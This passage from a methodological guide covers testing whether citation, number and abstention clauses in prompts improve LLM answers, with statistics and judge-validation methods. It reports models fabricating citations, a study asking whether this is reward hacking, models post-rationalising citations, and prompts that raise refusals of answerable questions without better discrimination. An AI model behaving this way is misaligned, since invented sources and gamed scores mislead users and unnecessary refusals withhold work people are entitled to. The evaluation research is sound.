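Three pairs of prompts did differ only in whether they required a citation. Zhao, Bhathena and colleagues found no feature of the prompts, including this requirement, that consistently affected answer quality. On one of their two datasets, GPT-4's scores varied by less than 4 points across the nine prompts, GPT-3.5's by about 6, and those of the two Llama 2 base models by about 15. The score counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, so one wrong digit would hardly have lowered it.

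### What four prompts did to fake citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, preregistered a comparison of prompts, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. The models had no documents or search tools, so every citation came from memory.

The 900 questions covered American federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight models answered each question once with each of four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. The models came from three families, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and three versions trained further, for example to follow instructions.

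The table gives the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, for all 12 models together.

| Prompt | Text added to the question | Well-known works | Rarely cited works | No correct citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Citations expected | Give at least two academic citations in a standard format. | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Abstention permitted | If unsure that a source exists, say so and do not guess. | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
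| Length-matched | Write a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs. | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

Among the models with further training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%. The length-matched prompt raised it to 45%, so longer answers account for only part of the increase. But where no correct citation existed, the length-matched prompt produced more fabrications than the request for citations. Without the length-matched prompt, Naboulsi could not have separated the effect of longer answers from the effect of asking for citations.

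The base models' rate instead fell from 9% to under 1% when the prompt asked for citations, but they rarely cited anything, so the drop does not show that they were more careful. Naboulsi then added three more models, including a base model whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The increase for models with further training stayed at about 40 points.

Allowing the models to abstain greatly reduced fabrication, partly because they cited less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% with the neutral prompt to 31.9%. The scoring counted an answer without citations as clean, so the drop in fabrication does not show how many real citations the models also withheld. Asking for citations produced more of them per answer, which gave each answer more chances to count as fabricated.

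Naboulsi also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for rarely cited works. Fabrication did rise steeply with training, but no more for those works than for well-known ones. Naboulsi asks in the title whether this is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. A simple scorer that used only surface features of citations rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. However, a model that merely follows the instruction to cite would also invent sources when it has none, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

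The exact rates are uncertain because an LLM judge with web search did much of the checking. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 80% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The study's first check, a search of publication databases, had also misclassified many fabricated citations as real. Correcting those errors widened the gap between the citation and length-matched prompts from 13 points to 28, so the gap's direction is more certain than its size.

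The judge's grading changed during the study. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of prompts, models and questions was nearly the same. If Naboulsi had graded all the answers to one prompt first, this shift would have looked like an effect of the prompt.

In a pilot with one commercial model, the length-matched prompt led to more fabrication than the request for citations. Before seeing the main results, Naboulsi decided that a gap of at least 5 points would support his explanation in one direction and count against it in the other. Under an earlier draft of this rule, no result would have counted against his explanation. A developer should likewise write down in advance which result would mean keeping the naive prompt.

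### Constraints that models obey only in form

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) asked four models for a paragraph with references on each of 144 research questions. The models again had no documents. The baseline prompt asked for five references. Three others each added one constraint: a range of publication years, a literature-survey structure with eight references, or a ban on claiming access to training documents. The fifth combined all three.

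The table shows the percentage of references that matched a real publication in two databases.

| Model | Baseline | Year range | Survey | Ban on claims | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The year range hurt the accuracy of the references most. At most 2.7% of references fell outside the range, but most of those within it did not match a real publication, so checking only the years would have revealed few errors. All the ranges ended in 2025 and most covered only a few years, so the models' training data probably contained few suitable papers.

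The share of real references is uncertain, because the program could neither confirm nor rule out 36% to 61% of them. In a hand check of 35 of these unresolved references, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

The design also does not separate some effects. The survey prompt changed both the structure and the number of references, each prompt had only one wording, and no prompt combined just two constraints. For Claude Sonnet, adding the separate effects predicts 18.1% with all three constraints, but the actual figure was 10.6%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts a negative percentage, so adding effects makes little sense when scores are close to zero.

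Neither study's rates apply to grounded answering, where the model can copy a real label from its prompt, but the same pressure to comply may still exist. If a prompt has the citation clause but not the insufficiency clause, and the model answers a question that the passages do not, it can meet the citation requirement only by citing a passage that does not support its claim. Comparing prompts C and CI on the unanswerable and out-of-scope questions would test this. A rule to use only 2025 figures could fail similarly if the model presents a 2024 figure as one for 2025.

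### Testing the difference question by question

When both prompts answer the same questions, the informative questions are those that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts are equally good, each of these should favour either prompt with equal probability, like a coin toss. *McNemar's exact test* calculates how surprising the actual split would be. If *n* questions differ and the less successful prompt wins *k* of them, then

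*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] ÷ 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. For an even split, *p* is 1. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

Suppose 16 questions differ and the constrained prompt wins 15 of them:

*p* = 2 × (1 + 16) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.0005.

A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. If 7 questions differ and the constrained prompt wins 6,

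*p* = 2 × (1 + 7) ÷ 128 = 0.125.

Equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight.

The total number of questions does not appear in the formula. *FutureBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 902 questions with each of two prompts and counted how often it adopted a false answer. The outcome differed on only 27 questions, which split 22 to 5. The rate changed by just 1.9 points, yet *p* is 0.002.

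An unpaired test is wrong for this design because both prompts answer the same questions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared three prompts for classifying documents, notes that an unpaired test is also less likely to detect a real difference.

A pilot of 30 questions can therefore establish very little. The next table gives the least one-sided split that reaches significance.

| Questions that differ | Split needed | *p* | Gain in a pilot of 30 |
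|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible (5 to 0 gives 0.063) | | |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 20 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 23 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 27 points |
| 16 | 13 to 3 | 0.021 | 33 points |

Any gain under 20 points will fail the test, even if it is real. The 6-to-1 split above would be a gain of 17 points in such a pilot, and a developer might easily mistake it for proof. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes this mistake in comparisons based on eight or fewer audio clips. An unpaired method flagged seven differences between human and AI judges, but only two passed the exact test, both with splits of 8 to 0.

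A small pilot is still useful for finding badly worded clauses and faulty code, and for estimating how often the prompts differ. The developer can then work out how many questions the real test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for this. For answers that are either right or wrong, it amounts to

*N* ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²,

where *d* is the share of questions that differ and *g* is the gain. With *N* questions, a real gain of that size has an 80% chance of reaching significance.

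In the pilot with the 6-to-1 split, *d* is 7 ÷ 30, or 23%. The test then needs about 58 questions if the true gain is 17 points, 175 if it is 10 points and 725 if it is 5. Gains in small pilots are often partly luck, so the developer should base the sample size on the smallest gain that would justify the stricter prompt, not on the pilot's gain. Ordinary sample-size calculators assume unpaired data, and Kotawala shows that a common way of adjusting their results gives about half the number required.

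Testing more prompts also makes false positives more likely. Eight prompts form 28 pairs, so even if they were all equally good, one or two pairs might appear significant. The developer should name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory, as *FutureBench* does.

### Repeated runs and shared sources

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run may favour one prompt by luck. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) removed one instruction at a time from a long prompt and repeated the runs. Most of the resulting differences were no larger than those between runs of the same prompt.

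Repeating runs makes the result for each question more reliable, but five runs of 30 questions still test only 30 questions, because all five share the same passages and difficulties. The developer should first average the runs for each question, then compare the prompts. Zhou and colleagues, who placed the evidence at several positions in the prompt, likewise averaged over the positions before comparing their strict and soft rules.

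McNemar's test needs a right-or-wrong result for each question, so average scores need a different method. In a *paired bootstrap*, a program draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the prompts. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Nanyonga and colleagues applied this to their 300 accident reports. The best prompt led the next by 0.75 points, but the range ran from −0.92 to 2.40, so the lead may be due to chance.

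Questions about the same document are not fully independent either. If the model misreads the headings of one table, it may get every question about that table wrong. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of questions per document and *r* is the correlation between results within a document. Take 200 questions spread evenly over ten annual reports, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the test is about as informative as 200 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 69 independent questions.

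The correlation varies between datasets. Nayakanti and colleagues asked 17 questions about each of 123 contracts and found almost no correlation within contracts. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard whose questions cover 14 subjects. For four of the pairs, the leaderboard had too few questions to detect a gap of the size shown. The number of such pairs rose to six when Kotawala allowed for correlation within subjects.

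When several questions rely on the same document, a developer can account for this by having the bootstrap resample whole documents, each with all its questions and runs. This works poorly with only a handful of documents, so a few questions on each of 50 reports make a better test than 40 questions on each of five.

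## Scoring the answers and reading the result

A significance test shows only whether a difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. The developer still has to choose how to score the answers, and some obvious scoring methods are biased towards the constrained prompt.

### Compliance and benefit

Only the constrained prompt asks for citations, so it will almost certainly produce more of them. Counting citations therefore measures compliance with the prompt. To test whether the constrained prompt improves the answers, the developer needs scores on which the naive prompt could also do well, such as how many answers are right, how many are wrong, and how quickly a reader can check them.

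| Clause | Score that favours the constrained prompt | Score that is fair to both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Share of claims with a label | Share of claims that the supplied passages support, with or without a label |
| Number | Share of figures without rounding | Share of figures with the right value, scale, year and subject, at the precision the user needs |
| Insufficiency | Number of abstentions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions, together with refusals of answerable ones |

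Graders have to recognize an abstention in any wording. With the naive prompt, the model might write that the report has no staff figure for 2025. A program that searches for "The evidence does not answer this question" would miss it.

Compliance counts can still help explain a disappointing result. If the constrained prompt brings no benefit and only 40% of its answers contain a citation, the model may not have followed the citation instruction, and clearer wording could help. If nearly all the answers contain one, rewording is less likely to help.

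### A test of 100 questions

Take an invented test with 80 questions that the documents answer and 20 that they do not.

| Outcome | Naive prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 68 | 60 |
| Answerable: wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Answerable: refused | 0 | 16 |
| Unanswerable: made up an answer | 14 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 6 | 18 |

With the naive prompt, the model gives 94 answers, of which 68 are right. With the constrained prompt, it gives 66, of which 60 are right. Accuracy among the answers given is therefore

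68 ÷ 94 = 72% for the naive prompt and 60 ÷ 66 = 91% for the constrained prompt.

Yet the number of right answers falls from 68 to 60. Counting correct abstentions as successes brings the totals to 74 and 78, which are nearly the same. An advocate of either prompt could pick a figure that favors it, so a report of the test should include all five rows.

With the constrained prompt, wrong answers fall from 26 to 6 and right answers fall by 8. The prompt is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times (8/20) as much harm as a right answer does good.

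### Better discrimination or more caution

The constrained prompt might help the model to recognize missing evidence, or it might only make the model readier to refuse. A simple check is to subtract the abstention rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones:

- Naive prompt: 6 ÷ 20 − 0 ÷ 80 = 0.30
- Constrained prompt: 18 ÷ 20 − 16 ÷ 80 = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Random refusals don't raise the score. If the constrained prompt had simply turned one in five of the naive prompt's answers into a refusal at random, the rates would have been 0.44 and 0.20, and the difference would have fallen to 0.24. It rose to 0.70 instead, which rules out random refusals as the explanation.

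The difference in refusal rates between unanswerable and answerable questions can grow even if the model gets no better at judging how well the passages fit a question. Suppose the model can already judge this roughly, and the constrained prompt only makes it require a closer fit before answering. Most of the extra refusals will then be on unanswerable questions, which increases the difference.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let *H* be the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and *F* the rate on answerable ones. Let *z*(*x*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the area to its left. Then

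*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures discrimination, and

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

is the criterion, which is lower for a model that abstains more readily. Because *z*(0) is infinite, researchers often add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The naive prompt then has *H* = 6.5 ÷ 21 = 0.31 and *F* = 0.5 ÷ 81 = 0.006, and the constrained prompt has *H* = 0.88 and *F* = 0.20.

| | *d*′ | *c* |
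|---|---|---|
| Naive prompt | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Constrained prompt | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Extra caution alone could account for the whole improvement in this measure. The next table shows how the simple difference changes as a model becomes more cautious while its *d*′ stays at 2.0.

| Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 31% | 0.30 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.59 |
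| 20% | 88% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.48 |

The invented test is too small to show which prompt better separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The naive prompt's *d*′ depends on its zero refusals on the 80 answerable questions. If its true refusal rate were 2%, a test of this size would still show no refusals one time in five, but its true *d*′ would be only about 1.5, and the constrained prompt would discriminate better. A developer could check by adding questions and testing a milder insufficiency clause, under which the model refuses about as few answerable questions as it does with the naive prompt. If the model still abstains on many more unanswerable questions than it does with the naive prompt, the clause has improved discrimination.

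Real prompts can make models more cautious without making them better at telling cases apart. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts that ranged from vague to explicit. The most explicit prompts included a rule for doubtful cases. Between the vaguest and the most explicit prompts, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more, while average *d*′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain. The result may not carry over to noticing missing evidence, which is a different task from refusing harmful requests, but an insufficiency clause is also an explicit rule for doubtful cases.

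### How the scoring rule changes the result

In practice, two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same answers very differently. The invented test leaves out this problem because it assumes a grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, asked twelve models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and supplied the relevant passage each time. A strict rule accepted an answer if it passed any of four tests, which Pall applied in this order: an exact match with the reference answer, similar wording, an identical set of numbers, or, for yes-or-no questions, the same first word. Pall then had an LLM judge, phi4-mini, grade the same answers except those to yes-or-no questions. The judge accepted any answer with the right final value or fact and ignored differences in format, extra working and rounding within 1%.

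The table shows four of the models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Strict rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (tied 7th) |

The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only twelve models, this is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

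Much of the scoring trouble involved numerical answers. The models had to show their calculations, although the system prompt told them to give only the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.9% on the calculation questions under the strict rule. A second annotator answered 44 of these questions, and the rule rejected eight of the answers even though they were equivalent to the reference and differed only in details such as currency symbols, units or the working shown. Pall found that answer length had no clear effect on the disagreement between the rule and the judge after he accounted for the task and the model.

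This problem particularly affects comparisons of prompts, because the number clause requires working, units and years, while the naive prompt does not. The next table applies three possible rules to answers about the utility's revenue in 2025. The reference answer is "$46.8 million".

| Answer | Same set of numbers as the reference | Any number within 1% | Stated result has the right value, scale and year |
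|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million (P2). | Fail, because of "2025" and "P2" | Pass | Pass |
| About $47 million. | Fail | Pass | Pass, but rounded |
| $46.8 thousand. | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Revenue rose from $46.8 million to $48.6 million. | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first rule penalizes the constrained prompt for following its instructions, and the second accepts all four answers. Only the third rule separates the right answers from the wrong ones, though it requires a program or grader to identify the figure each answer gives as its result.

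Similarity of wording is an even worse test for figures. Pall's strict rule checked it before comparing the numbers and required a score of only 0.72. A full sentence that gave $48.6 million instead of $46.8 million would score above 0.9 and pass.

The tolerance for rounding also affects how models rank. Pall ran the judge with tolerances of zero, 0.1% and 1%, and seven of the twelve models moved by at least four ranks, with LLaMA-3.3-70B going from third to tenth. At a tolerance of 1%, the judge accepts "about $47 million" for "$46.8 million", so the score doesn't reflect whether the number clause prevented that rounding. A developer can report one score for exact figures and another for figures within the rounding that users accept. If the clause improves only the first score, it helps only users who need exact figures.

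Sending a judge only the answers that fail a strict rule saves money, but it can only raise scores, because the judge never reviews the answers that passed. When Pall accepted any answer that either method accepted, DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from last place to a tie for first.

### Evidence and permission to abstain

In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured how much the supplied text itself contributes. They wrote questions in Spanish, mostly about Mexican financial regulation, and retrieved up to three passages for each. AI agents then checked whether the passages contained every fact in the reference answer, and found that they did for 98 of the 135 questions with any passages.

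Given the passages, eleven models answered 95 to 98 of these 98 questions correctly. When ten of them answered again without the passages, they got only 16 to 36 right. But the instructions also changed, from always answering to being allowed to abstain. The drop of 63 to 81 percentage points therefore combines the effects of removing the passages and allowing abstention.

Hu and colleagues also ran both prompts without evidence on 56 other questions for which the search had found no passages. Eight of the ten models showed no significant difference between the prompts. When told always to answer, Qwen3.8-27B answered seven more questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 six more, but neither difference would remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. Permission to abstain therefore seems to explain little of the much larger drop.

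An insufficiency clause can still be useful despite this small effect. The score counts only right answers, and permission to abstain can hardly increase their number. The clause is mainly meant to replace wrong answers with abstentions, but this score treats the two as equally bad.

The near-perfect scores with evidence also limit what a comparison of prompts could find. If a model already answers 98 out of 98 questions correctly, no clause can improve its accuracy on them. Detecting a benefit would require harder questions or questions that the documents do not answer.

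Hu and colleagues initially found that two models each failed about 14% of the 135 questions, including 16 that both failed. After checking the passages, they attributed none of the 16 to a shared model error. The passages lacked the answer in 13 cases, the question was faulty in two, and the reference answer was out of date in one. A developer should look for such defects before blaming a prompt, because otherwise a model that correctly reports missing evidence would lose points. The person or program checking the passages should not know how the models did. The agents in this study could see the models' results, which may have influenced their labels.

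Hu and colleagues also tested how repeatable the grading was. One judge graded the same 192 answers three times and never changed a verdict. When the models generated their answers three times, the verdict changed on 6 questions for one model and 16 for another. The answers therefore varied more than the grading did.

A repeatable judge can still be wrong. If the reference answer was out of date, the judge would mark the current figure as an error every time. Hu and colleagues have no valid figure for how well the judge agrees with people. One author rated 40 answers, but the file contained ratings for three he had reportedly skipped, so they withdrew the result.

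### Checking an LLM judge against people

Overall agreement with people can make a useless judge look good. Of the 66 answers that the constrained prompt produced in the invented test, 60 were right. A judge that approved every answer would agree with a careful human grader 91% of the time and catch no errors. A developer should therefore measure *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, separately from *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

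1. Sample answers from both prompts, with enough wrong ones to estimate specificity. The constrained prompt's six wrong answers would be too few.
2. Have two people grade each answer against the passages and the reference, without knowing which prompt produced it or what the judge decided. A third person can settle disagreements.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each prompt.
4. After any change to the judge's instructions, repeat the check on new answers.

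Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use these rates to correct a score:

corrected accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would, on average, score the naive prompt's answers at 73.4% and the constrained prompt's at 84.5%, a gap of 11 points. Correcting these scores with the formula gives the true figures of 72.3% and 90.9%, a gap of nearly 19 points. A judge that has the same error rates on both prompts' answers therefore makes the difference look smaller than it is.

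A judge that makes different errors on each prompt's answers can give the prompts different scores even when they are equally accurate. Suppose 80% of the answers are right with either prompt, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones. If it rejects 90% of the wrong answers without citations but only 60% of the wrong answers with them, it will score the naive prompt at 74% and the constrained prompt at 80%. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the sample as on the test, so each prompt needs its own sample.

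There is good reason to expect such a bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers to the same question so that the worse answer had more of some superficial feature. They then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

| Judge | Citations | Confident tone | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
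| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 23.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

These judges are old, and the strongest of the three was much harder to sway. A bias toward citations and details favours the constrained prompt, but a bias toward confident answers favours the naive one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also cites a finding that judges give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. To limit these effects, a program can remove the passage labels before the judge grades correctness, and graders can count abstentions separately. Human graders need the same precautions, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references swayed people as well as models.

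People are still needed when a second judge grades the answers. In Pall's study, phi4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed on about a fifth of the 874 answers that both graded. Pall settled these disagreements himself, siding with Gemini in 57% and with phi4-mini in 43%.

Validating a judge takes many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200, even if the judge can grade unlimited answers. They also tested seven judges on a public set of human preferences, and none gave a more precise estimate than people would have by grading the same number of test answers directly. The invented test has only 200 answers, so having people grade all of them would be simpler. A judge becomes more useful when a developer has thousands of answers or repeats the test often.

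### What a comparison can establish

A well-run comparison shows how many fewer wrong answers and how many fewer right answers the constrained prompt produced on one kind of question. The result supports claims only about the model version, passages, two prompt wordings and scoring rule used in the comparison, so broader claims need further tests.

| Claim | Why the comparison does not establish it | Further test |
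|---|---|---|
| A particular clause caused the improvement. | The prompts differ in three clauses. | Switch each clause on and off separately. |
| The cited passage caused the answer. | The model may have added the citation to an answer from memory. | Remove or alter the passage and ask again. |
| The answers are true. | The graders rely on the same documents as the model. | Check a sample against independent or later sources. |
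| The result holds for newer models. | The test used one version of one model. | Rerun the saved questions on each new version. |
| Users are better served. | No users took part. | Have people do real tasks with answers from each prompt. |

The claim about the cited passage is easy to overlook, because a passage can support an answer without having produced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term *post-rationalization* for cases where the model arrives at an answer first and then finds a passage to cite. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this with a prompt much like the constrained one. It required a citation for every sentence and allowed "I don't know". After Qwen2.5-7B had answered, the researchers copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again.

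In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt. Between 9% and 15% of citations switched sources in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 3% on web text.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cited the altered passage may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage did contain the copied words. They also tested only one small base model and three versions of it trained to search.

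Removing the cited passage is a more direct test. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for it: the probability that the model makes a claim with the document present minus the probability with the document removed. If the model gives the utility's 2025 revenue as $46.8 million in all of ten runs with P2 and in none without it, the score is 1 and the answer depends on P2. If it still gives that figure in nine out of ten runs without P2, the score is 0.1. The model may have learned the figure in training, or another passage may also contain it. To tell these apart, the developer can change the figure to $49.3 million everywhere in the documents. A model that takes the figure from the text will report the new one.

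A developer could check for errors in the documents themselves by comparing a sample of figures with a later report that restates them, or with the company's filings to a regulator.

Results may not carry over to newer models because both discrimination and caution change between versions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both in agents that should sometimes decline to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, *d*′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion from 0.13 to 0.47, so the newer model was better at recognizing when to abstain but leaned more towards acting. Between two DeepSeek models, *d*′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. A clause that makes one model suitably cautious could therefore be too weak for its successor, or too strict if the criterion falls instead.

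Which prompt serves users better depends on what they do with the answers. Asking which answers they prefer is not enough, since fake references can impress people. A better test would randomly assign people to answers from one prompt or the other, give everyone access to the documents, and measure how often people decide correctly and how long they take. It should include some wrong answers with plausible citations, to see how often people open the cited passage and notice the error. It should also track what people do when the model abstains, because someone who then finds the missing document benefits, while someone who turns to a less reliable source may end up worse off than with a cautious guess.
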